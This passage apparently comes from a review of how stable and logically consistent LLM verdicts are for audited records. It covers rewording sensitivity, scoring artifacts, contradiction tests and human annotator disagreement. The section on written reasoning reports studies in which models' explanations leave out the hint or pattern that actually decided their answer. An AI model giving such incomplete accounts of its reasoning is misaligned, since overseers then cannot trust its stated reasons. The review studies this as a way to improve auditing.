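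Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested judgements closer to those an audited system would record. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether cover for "car accessories" extends to a damaged navigation system, and put each question in nine forms. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in all nine forms for only 5 disputes. That figure makes the model look worse than it was, because some of the forms are confusing for people too. In one, the reader has to say whether they disagree with the statement that John is not covered by the insurance. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 disputes.

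The other models did worse, and most of them were small or had little training beyond pretraining on text. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, though its judgments still did not closely match people's.

Negation is a particular risk. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images, and found that switching between asking about presence and asking about absence, without changing the meaning, altered 25% to 35% of answers. Replacing a word with a synonym had the least effect. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a paraphrasing prompt that included an instruction to avoid negations. This makes it easier to preserve the meaning but leaves out a kind of rewording that matters in audits, where one reviewer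 may ask whether all the required measurements are present and another whether any are missing.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from rigid scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. For multiple-choice questions, a common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and ignores what it would write. For open questions, software may look for an exact phrase. If a new prompt template leads the model to give the right answer in a different form, these methods mark it wrong.

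The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 instruction templates each. Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another LLM compared each written answer with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the open models also became far more stable. On a mathematics benchmark whose software already recognised equivalent expressions, the usual scoring was about as stable as scoring by the LLM.

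This is a strong objection to the older results, and a 76-point swing from layout alone should not be taken as typical of today's models. But the same paper shows that some sensitivity remains. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 73% of the questions, the answers under the 12 templates were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 88% for short factual questions but only 52% for very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence of stability, which is reasonable for average scores. For individual records, however, the choice of template affected whether the answer was right on 27% of the questions.

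As with repeated runs, any two templates disagree less often than that 27%. If one template out of 12 gives a different result, 11 of the 66 possible pairs disagree, and if the templates split six to six, 36 pairs do. Two templates picked at random would therefore have disagreed on between 4.5% and 15% of the questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues found changes of a similar size in Yes/No verdicts. Rigid scoring can hardly explain those changes, since they asked for one of two words and nearly every reply from the models in the table was readable.

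Rigid scoring can also cause failures in a working system. If a rewording leads the model to write "The requirement is met" instead of "Satisfied", the software that files the verdict may record nothing. An organisation can prevent this by restricting the model's output to the permitted labels, but a rewording could still lead the model to choose a different label.

Some evidence from newer models is more favourable. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things they would protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Another model reworded the 285 questions, and two more independently checked the meaning, leaving 262. The researchers found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living creature first. However, this result concerns overall rates, and the experiments by Faghih and colleagues show that a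 rate can stay steady even when many individual answers change.

### Do fixed templates solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is a fixed template. The organisation writes the instruction once, and software inserts the requirement and the document. Two inspectors who check the same record then send exactly the same text, and a deterministic system gives them the same verdict. A fixed template also gives the organisation a specific wording to validate. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) sensibly treats typing errors, line breaks and synonyms as noise that a template should withstand, but a restructured instruction as a new measuring instrument that needs its own validation.

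But a template can't control how the manufacturer words its documents. One notice will use "recalled" and another "withdrawn", and one report will have "ten meters" and another "10". *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) found that changing the format of numbers altered 63.1% of Mistral-7B's answers to reasoning problems, compared with 27.3% for a less disruptive kind of edit. Mistral-7B is small and old, so this figure is probably far too high for a current model, but an organisation should test for the effect on its own documents.

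A fixed template also hides how some verdicts depend on an arbitrary choice of words. Suppose a company has Claude Opus 4.7 give Yes/No verdicts on 1,000 records that resemble the items in *JudgeSense*. Switching to another, equally reasonable instruction would change about 40 verdicts, whereas rerunning the same instruction would change about 10. If the company uses only one template, nobody reading the file can tell which verdicts the other instruction would have changed. In a formal system, two equivalent versions of a rule lead to the same conclusions.

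*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs can write many variations of a prompt but can't tell which will work, so the organisation has to test candidate templates on cases with known answers. It should do this before it sees results on its own products. Otherwise, anyone with an interest in the outcome could keep trying templates until one gives the desired verdict. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping" and warn of it in court cases.

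Rewording is more useful for finding doubtful cases. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four models chose the better of two responses, then chose again after the researchers swapped the order. The original verdict matched the reference answer 60% to 69% of the time when the choice survived the swap, but only 47% to 51% of the time when it did not, which is no better than chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise found that an alternative template added the most inconsistency to questions that were already borderline. The template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, a sample too small to give a reliable rate.

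Faghih and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to have the model paraphrase a question and then answer with all the paraphrases in view. They report more correct answers from six of seven models, but for most, wrong answers increased far more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer much less often. The extra correct answers would not justify the extra errors in an audited record, where Cannot determine is often the right label.

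Running two or three validated templates separately and sending any disagreement to a person is safer than relying on one template. A fixed template is still needed to rerun the request and get the same verdict, but it doesn't make that verdict any less dependent on wording. An organisation that can't run several templates on every record can run them on a sample. If a second template changed 12 verdicts out of 300, the rate of changed verdicts across all similar records would probably be between 2% and 7%.

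## Tests of logical consistency and of stated reasons

A model can give the same answer to every wording of one question and still contradict itself on a related question. For example, it might always say that pump 7 must be quarantined, yet also accept that no pump from lot 12 needs quarantine. If pump 7 is from lot 12, at least one of those answers is wrong, and a reviewer can see this without knowing anything about pumps. To test logical consistency, researchers ask a model related questions and check whether all its answers could be true together. This requires no answer key, so they can also test forecasts of events that haven't happened.

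Contradictions do more harm when a program goes on to reason from the model's answers. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so a single pair of them could let an inference engine derive that every pump in the hospital is safe. (Logicians have also developed logics that tolerate contradictions.)

### Four tests on the pump example

| Test | Rule | Statements about pumps | Violation |
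|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Either a statement or its negation is true, but not both | "Pump 7 must be quarantined"; "It is false that pump 7 must be quarantined" | Accepting both |
| Contraposition | "If A, then B" is equivalent to "If not B, then not A" | "If a pump's lot is recalled, the pump must be quarantined"; "If a pump need not be quarantined, its lot is not recalled" | Accepting one and rejecting the other |
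| Transitivity | If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C | Pump 7 is more urgent than pump 8; pump 8 is more urgent than pump 9 | Ranking pump 9 above pump 7 |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true | "Pump 7 is from lot 12"; "Lot 12 is recalled"; both joined by "and" | Accepting each part but rejecting the whole |

If the file doesn't settle whether pump 7 must be quarantined, "Cannot determine" is the right answer to both the question and its negation, so giving it twice is not a contradiction.

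When a model gives probabilities instead of labels, the conjunction rule sets a range:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to pump 7 being from lot 12 and an 80% probability to lot 12 being recalled. To be consistent, it must assign a probability between 70% and 80% to both being true.

A model can pass such tests and still be wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who gives every event a probability of 50% will always pass the negation test.

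### Negation and contraposition

Older models failed even simple cases. Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) takes this example from *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024), which tested open models.

Newer models rarely fail so plainly. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Gu and Chen tested five models on 350 logic questions, each with an original version and four reformulations. Each of the last three columns of the table shows how often a model answered both the original and one of the reformulations correctly.

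| Model | Original right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
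| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

Gu and Chen used an answer key, so a model that gave wrong but compatible answers to all five versions of a question would count as inconsistent. This hardly affects the result for GPT-5.4-mini. It answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3%, so it must have contradicted itself on at least 38.6% of the questions.

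That rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary files, because many of the reformulations are unnatural. In one, the question is whether it is "NOT the case that it is NOT true" that cats are mammals, a phrasing few inspectors would use. GPT-5.4 without reasoning was fully consistent on only half of the questions built from nested negations.

The effect of reasoning on GPT-5.4 is more worrying for a hospital whose rule covers "any pump". High reasoning effort raised the model's consistency on nested negation from 50% to 94%, but lowered its consistency on questions about "every" and "some" from 92% to 20%. It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" on 119 of those 250 questions. The overall score stayed at 86.6%, so it did not reflect either change.

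Some negative questions are ambiguous in English. "Is it not correct that pump 7 must be quarantined?" usually invites agreement, whereas "Is it incorrect that...?" asks for a judgement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compares the two forms with the same content and warns that the first may prompt a model to agree with the questioner. A template can avoid the problem by asking "Is it false that...?"

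Larger models can still handle negation poorly. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested models trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. The models did poorly on negation and on statements that exclude each other, and larger models satisfied some of the constraints less often than smaller ones.

### Rankings that go in circles

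An organisation might have an LLM rank incident reports by urgency, comparing two at a time. If the model puts report A above B, B above C and C above A, no ranking fits all three answers.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents in pairs. They then checked the 56 possible groups of three summaries for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. On average, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the groups formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a judge who chooses at random. Yet between a third and two-thirds of the documents, depending on the model and the criterion, had at least one cycle. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 groups formed cycles.

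Cycles are most likely among items of nearly equal quality, so they may do little harm in the middle of a list. They matter more if the organisation investigates only the ten most urgent reports, because the report in tenth place may depend on which pairs the software compared first.

Other tasks produced higher rates. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. Much of this inconsistency may come from the order in which the two items are presented. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the summaries were swapped, and found cycles in at most 1.7% of the remaining groups. In one case the filter left only 117 of 800 groups, but a simple swap test evidently removes many of the doubtful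 comparisons.

Consistency also depends on what the model is judging. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested ten older models. When the two items being compared were swapped, one DeepSeek model kept its verdict 73% of the time on the coherence of summaries and 92% of the time on the order of events. Asking a model which recall notice came first is therefore safer than asking which incident is more serious.

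### Probabilities that do not add up

Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini on questions from prediction markets. They counted a violation when its forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. The model broke the negation rule in 58% of cases and the conjunction rule in 24%. In 27%, it gave an event a noticeably higher probability than a second event that must happen if the first does.

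These rates overstate the model's errors in logic. In 56% of cases, o1-mini also gave noticeably different probabilities to two wordings of the same question, so most of the negation failures could be ordinary instability that would appear in any pair of related questions.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separates the two causes using the law of total probability, which links a direct answer to answers about separate possibilities. Suppose the label on pump 7 is smudged and a model assigns a 70% chance that the pump is from lot 12. It gives a 90% chance of quarantine if the pump is from lot 12 and 10% if it is not. The overall chance of quarantine must then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. If the model answers 80% when asked directly, its answers conflict.

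Potash put such questions to seven current models in separate requests. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same larger average gap, equivalent to about 6 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. When Potash reworded a subset of the questions, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps persisted across the rewordings, so asking again would not remove them.

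Gemini 3.8 Flash kept almost every label unchanged across Suzuki's repeated runs. A model can therefore be highly repeatable and still have a lasting inconsistency, although Potash's comparison uses only 95 items and different tasks.

In every model, the average error of answers with large gaps was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of answers with small gaps. An organisation could therefore ask for a verdict both directly and in parts, then have a person review the records where the two verdicts differ most.

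Combining several models adds another source of conflict. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), different LLMs estimated the chances of different outcomes of the 2026 New York governor's election. They gave 83%, 26% and 24% to three mutually exclusive outcomes. Each estimate may look reasonable on its own, but together they add up to about 133%.

### Repairing contradictions

A solver can repair contradictions in a model's answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes BeliefBank, a system that stores the answers and reverses those that clash with the rest. BeliefBank uses a weighted MaxSAT solver, which looks for the true and false values that break the least important constraints.

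Suppose a model is 95% confident that pump 7 is from lot 12, 90% that lot 12 is recalled, and 60% that pump 7 need not be quarantined. Under the hospital's rule, these can't all be true. The solver rejects the answer with the lowest confidence and concludes that pump 7 must be quarantined. But if the model had been 97% confident that pump 7 need not be quarantined, the solver would have rejected the recall instead, and the result would have been consistent but wrong. In an audited system, the recall notice should be a fact that the solver cannot reject.

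Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can also make models more consistent, as Ghosh and colleagues found with their open models. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), models trained with a penalty for breaking logical rules outperformed models that relied on an external solver. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), training a forecaster on how events turned out reduced violations in one experiment, even without an explicit reward for consistency.

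*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, by Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), has the most informative comparison. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1 and generated related questions for each one, such as its opposite. They then trained a small model to revise each group of forecasts together, using the reasoning behind each forecast. The table gives changes from the original forecasts. Forecast error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

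| Method | Forecast error | Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Events that imply one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained supervisory model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection onto a consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| LLM without fine-tuning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Perfect consistency is clearly easy to achieve, since the LLM without fine-tuning removed every measured violation. However, that LLM also made the forecasts worse. When Yuan, Alur and colleagues withheld the original reasoning from their trained model, its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning evidently held information about which of the conflicting forecasts to trust.

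Other repairs confirm that consistency and accuracy can improve separately. Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts until they passed one test, but the adjusted forecasts did not reliably do better on other tests or against real outcomes. Gupta and Kumar tried to remove cycles from rankings, but the rankings came no closer to human judgement. An organisation that uses a repair step should also store the original answers, because a conflict between them is a sign that the case needs attention.

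### Whether the answer depends on the supplied documents

A model's answers can be consistent because they all come from its memory rather than the text it was given. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested for this by replacing premises at random. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The three models tested were about twice as likely to report a false entailment when they already classified the conclusion as true.

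Current models do much better when the text contradicts what they remember. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave the names of 995 public figures to ordinary people in invented stories. One story might describe a plumber in Winnipeg with a film star's name. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised nearly all the names, but none ever gave the famous person's occupation, age or country when the story stated a different one.

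The old fault returned in one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, when the story left those details out. The right answer was then "cannot determine", but the model gave the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for invented ones. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so a reviewer who checked them against an encyclopedia instead of looking for a supporting passage would have passed nearly all of them.

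An audited file has the same gap whenever a document omits information about a well-known manufacturer that was in the model's training data. A prompt promising a bonus for specific answers raised the rate of unsupported labels by 12.4 points, and one warning that inaccurate annotators would be dropped raised it by 8.7 points. A template that discourages the answer "Cannot determine" could have a similar effect.

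Wang and Song eliminated the problem either by adding a one-sentence warning that the person might share a name with someone famous or by replacing the name with a placeholder. Both methods caused some difficulty in labelling gender, for which a name can be legitimate evidence. A hospital could likewise replace manufacturers' names with codes, as long as no rule depends on the manufacturer.

A model may also favour its own earlier conclusion after the documents change. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise conclusions after new evidence and found a statistically significant bias towards the old conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended reasoning nearly eliminated the bias in Qwen3-32B, the only model for which the benchmark reports a separate result. If the manufacturer cancels the recall of lot 12, sending a new request with the current documents is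 therefore safer than telling the model about the change in the same conversation.

### How errors build up over many steps

Many verdicts depend on a chain of smaller ones. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 50 steps are right in about 60% of chains (0.99⁵⁰). Lenat and Marcus's hundred-step arguments have the same problem.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Gu and Chen's results show that it can fail badly. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort was inconsistent on 47 of the 350 questions, and 40 of those were in the category about "every" and "some", which made up a seventh of the test.

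Clustering of this kind leaves more chains free of errors. Suppose that every step is right in 90% of files, while the other 10% contain a difficult type of rule that makes each step fail 10% of the time. Overall, 99% of steps are still right, but about 90% of 50-step chains now contain no error. At this accuracy, the share of error-free chains can range from 50%, if every error falls in a different chain, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of chains.

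Clustered errors are harder to remove by repetition, however. A model that misreads "every" in one run will probably misread it in a second, so comparing the two runs won't reveal the error. Persistent gaps like those Potash found in Gemini's answers have the same effect. If errors were also independent between runs, two runs would both fail at a given step only 0.01% of the time, and someone who correctly resolved every disagreement would raise the success rate for 50 steps from 60% to 99.5%.

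In a real chain of inferences, an early mistake becomes a premise for later steps, although a model sometimes corrects it. A success rate measured on short, separate questions may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of a forty-page report.

### Written reasoning as an audit trail

Models can write out their reasoning, and an organisation may want to file it as the explanation of a verdict. To test whether this reasoning describes how the model reached the verdict, researchers can change something in the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change.

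In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. Their explanations gave plausible reasons about the subject and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Reasoning models do better, but not well enough. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now well behind the best, so the exact rates are out of date, but the results still show that long, detailed reasoning can omit something that determined the answer.

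Another method is to edit the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stayed the same, the written steps had probably not determined it. The results varied widely between tasks, so an organisation can't assume that a finding on mathematics problems applies to questions about its contracts.

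*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that reading the output more closely won't solve the problem. It tested methods for detecting when open models relied on memory instead of the supplied text. Existing detectors scored between 0.55 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that used the models' internal calculations scored between 0.71 and 0.95, and its scores barely fell when the researchers removed the signals visible in the output. Customers of hosted services normally can't access those calculations.

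An auditor may not need to know how a model reached its answer, because a reason that holds up against the documents supports the verdict even if the model relied on a hint instead. Checking reasons on their merits also catches some bad ones. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to reason step by step often defended a believable conclusion that did not follow from the premises. A reviewer can find the faulty step in the text without knowing what caused it.

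The reviewer should preferably not be another LLM working alone. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models wrote and judged proofs in a simple notation, and their judgements repeatedly conflicted. Even Grok 4 misapplied the elementary rule by which "pump 7 is from lot 12 or lot 21" and "pump 7 is not from lot 12" together imply "pump 7 is from lot 21". A short program can apply that rule without error once someone has put the steps into formal notation.

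A check on the merits has two weaknesses. First, an explanation may quote only genuine passages but omit one that points the other way, so the reviewer has to search the file as well as follow the citations. Second, where the evidence supports more than one reading, as with the requirement about meters "in this study", a model can write a defensible reason for either verdict, so the reason can't show why the model chose the one it did.

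Someone may allege that a verdict depended on something improper, such as the manufacturer's reputation. The model's own account of its reasons would be weak evidence for or against this. The organisation could instead run the request many times with the manufacturer's name and many times with a placeholder, and compare how often each label appears.

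## Studies of how far people agree on what follows from a text

A changed verdict is clearly a fault when the documents allow only one answer. But competent readers sometimes disagree about what a document implies, and then there may be no single correct label for a system to repeat. Researchers have measured this disagreement by having many people judge the same short texts. Some companies have run similar exercises, called noise audits, with their own professionals.

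### Disagreement that more votes do not remove

People who build test sets for natural-language inference usually collect a few votes on each item and treat the majority label as correct. This makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness, since careless errors should cancel out as votes accumulate. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested that assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They took 500 pairs of texts and statements from five existing test sets and had 50 people rate each statement, given its text, on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

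If every pair had one right answer, the ratings for each pair should cluster around a single point. For most pairs they did, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster. Allowing for extra clusters generally helped to predict ratings that the researchers had set aside, so the split did not depend on who happened to rate the pair. In one disputed pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

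Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 votes on each of 3,113 items and named the dataset ChaosNLI. They chose items on which only three of the original five voters had agreed, about 15% of the two test sets they drew on. New voters had to pass an entry test, and the researchers blocked anyone who got too many easy items wrong. The last column of the table gives the chance that two readers choose different labels, calculated the same way as for two runs of a model.

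| Text | Statement | Original five votes | 100 new votes | Two readers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone glides through the air at sunrise, strapped to a very large parachute | "The person is falling to safety with the parachute" | 3 follows, 2 left open | 50 follows, 50 left open | 50% |
| A woman is sitting on a bench "wearing headphones" | "A woman is listening to music" | 3 follows, 2 left open | 7 follows, 93 left open | 13% |
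| A man sees Adrin cock two pistols | "He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols" | 2 follows, 3 left open | 94 follows, 5 left open, 1 contradicts | 11% |

All three items originally split the voters three to two. With 100 votes, the parachute item was still split, while the other two had a clear answer, opposite to the original label. The majority changed on 25% of the items from one test set and 32% of those from the other. A hospital that has five people label its test cases therefore can't tell from a close vote whether a case is ambiguous or some of the labelers made mistakes.

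When a separate group of 100 people judged 200 items from each test set, their votes split in much the same proportions as the original group's. The majority label was less stable. It differed between the two groups on 6% of the items from one set and 14% from the other.

More context doesn't necessarily make people agree more. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence, the variance of the ratings was 0.34, 0.41 and 0.56 respectively. For example, readers generally agreed that "boating" leaves open whether anyone is picnicking, but a paragraph about boating on a particular canal led some to rule it out. The researchers call this result preliminary because longer texts are also more tiring to judge. Suzuki saw a similar pattern in several LLMs, whose labels changed less often when he supplied six passages instead of whole documents.

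Logical complexity explains little of the disagreement. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tagged words such as "not", "every" and "most" in the ChaosNLI items and found that these words accounted for only 3% to 5% of the variation in how much voters disagreed. In one item, the text is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the statement is that some are very unhelpful. Of 100 voters, 25 thought the statement followed, 26 thought the text contradicted it and 49 thought the text left it open. Formal notation would not settle this disagreement, because someone would first have to decide whether "can be" implies "but sometimes aren't".

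### Mistakes and legitimate differences

Some of these votes must be mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) found a way to separate mistakes from reasonable differences. Four annotators trained in computational linguistics labelled 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense.

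In one example, the text was that newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement was that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator had marked this as a contradiction because the text gives a price in cents. The annotator rejected that reason on a second reading, although two colleagues accepted it. The text gives only the lowest price, so the highest could still be $5.

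The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if the annotators who chose it no longer accepted any of their reasons for it. By this definition, 129 of 878 labels, or about 15%, were errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed the reasons that annotators had given and later rejected. It reached 0.69 when they kept only reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Even then, the items averaged 1.28 labels each, so some of the disagreement was legitimate.

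An organisation could use the same procedure on its own records, and an LLM could do part of the checking. When the researchers had GPT-4 score the reasons, 46 of the 100 labels it rated most doubtful were errors, compared with 47 for the best method based on colleagues' judgements and about 15 for random selection. In *EVADE* (2025), LLMs both wrote and checked the reasons. Discarding the weakest reasons brought the remaining labels closer to the ChaosNLI votes, but discarding too many moved them away again.

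### Can repeated runs stand in for a panel?

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) tested whether the spread of an LLM's answers over many runs can be used to estimate how people's answers would vary. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each of 210 statements was on a scale from 0 to 100. One statement, for example, was that crops died after a drought. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated every statement 30 times.

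A new group of people gave almost the same average ratings as the first, with a correlation of 0.98 on the 30 items they judged. The models came close to the human ratings for very likely and very unlikely statements, but they rarely gave a rating near the middle. Their answers almost never varied as much as people's. Raising the temperature or instructing the models to play different characters did not produce a human-like spread. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought the spread closer to the human one but did not match it.

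A model can therefore give the same label 20 times on a question on which readers disagree, so counts from repeated runs can greatly understate how ambiguous the document is.

Written reasoning may make this worse. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave seven open models one another's reasoning on ChaosNLI items. The reasoning text accounted for about 99% of the differences in accuracy, so it largely determined which label ranked first. But how closely the models' probabilities matched the spread of human votes depended mostly on which model was answering. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that models predicted disagreement less well when they used the kind of reasoning trained on problems with checkable answers. This is probably because such training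 rewards a model for settling on one answer. In Suzuki's experiment, more reasoning usually made labels more repeatable, so a setting that improves repeatability could also hide that the question is open.

### Noise audits of professionals

The voters in these studies were mostly members of the public judging everyday sentences. Professionals with training and written procedures might agree more. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects evidence on how much professionals agree, and defines noise as unwanted variability in their judgements.

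Their best-known example is an audit at a large insurance company. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*, 48 underwriters priced the same cases. The audit expressed the gap between two underwriters as a percentage of their average price. If one quotes $9,500 and another $16,700, the gap is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, so they differ by 55%. The median difference was also 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, and the company's claims adjusters differed by 43%. When 828 executives from various industries were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, their median answer was 10%.

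Similar results come from other professions. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm whose analysts' valuations of the same company, based on the same accounts, differed by an average of 44%. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* cites a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

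Collins argues on his blog that these audits don't require anyone to know the right answer, because two inconsistent decisions can't both be right. That is reasonable for a company that wants one price for one risk. It is less convincing for the parachute item, where two different labels both seem defensible. An organisation may still want a uniform verdict in such cases for fairness, but that verdict would be a convention.

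The 55% figure is also a poor defence of an LLM that changes its answer between runs. The audit compared different people, so the equivalent test for LLMs would compare different models. Rerunning one model is more like giving the same underwriter the same file twice. Kahneman and Sibony recognise that people also contradict themselves in this way, but the insurance figures do not measure how often.

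### Experts and LLMs on the same cases

Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*. They had four LLMs score 122 patient summaries by medical students, five times each, on a six-part marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 4, at temperature 0, gave almost exactly the same scores every time. But even with the best prompt, Claude matched the consensus of two experts on only 71% of scores, while the slightly less repeatable Mistral Large matched 77%. Nearly all of Claude's disagreements with the experts would recur on every run.

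The experts scored the summaries only once, so the study can't show whether their scores were more or less repeatable than the models'. Likewise, in *Assessing diagnostic performance of multimodal AI and human experts* (2026), three AI systems read a set of dental radiographs twice, but the radiologists read them only once. In a fair test, the experts would judge the same cases again after several weeks, mixed with new cases so that the old ones were harder to recognise. The second round of *VariErr NLI* came after a similar delay, but the annotators saw their colleagues' reasons, which may have changed their minds.

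LLMs can do well by a different measure, their correlation with the average of experts' scores. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts had an average correlation of only 0.158 with one another, whereas an LLM's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the experts' average. These figures aren't directly comparable, because averaging removes much of the individual variation. If the experts were statistically alike, one expert's scores would correlate at roughly 0.34 with the average of the other fifteen, so the LLM was still much closer to the consensus than a typical expert would be.

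### "People vary too"

These results support the common argument that some variation in LLM output must be acceptable because people vary too. Audits already rely on human judgement, so a company that demands identical output from an LLM but has never checked whether its own reviewers agree applies a double standard. The executives' guess of 10% suggests that few companies have checked.

An auditor can ask a reviewer how she understood the phrase "in this study", and her answer may draw on what she remembers, whereas an LLM asked later can only generate a new explanation. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, since people also invent reasons afterwards. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* caught many errors using only written reasons, which an LLM can supply when it gives its verdict.

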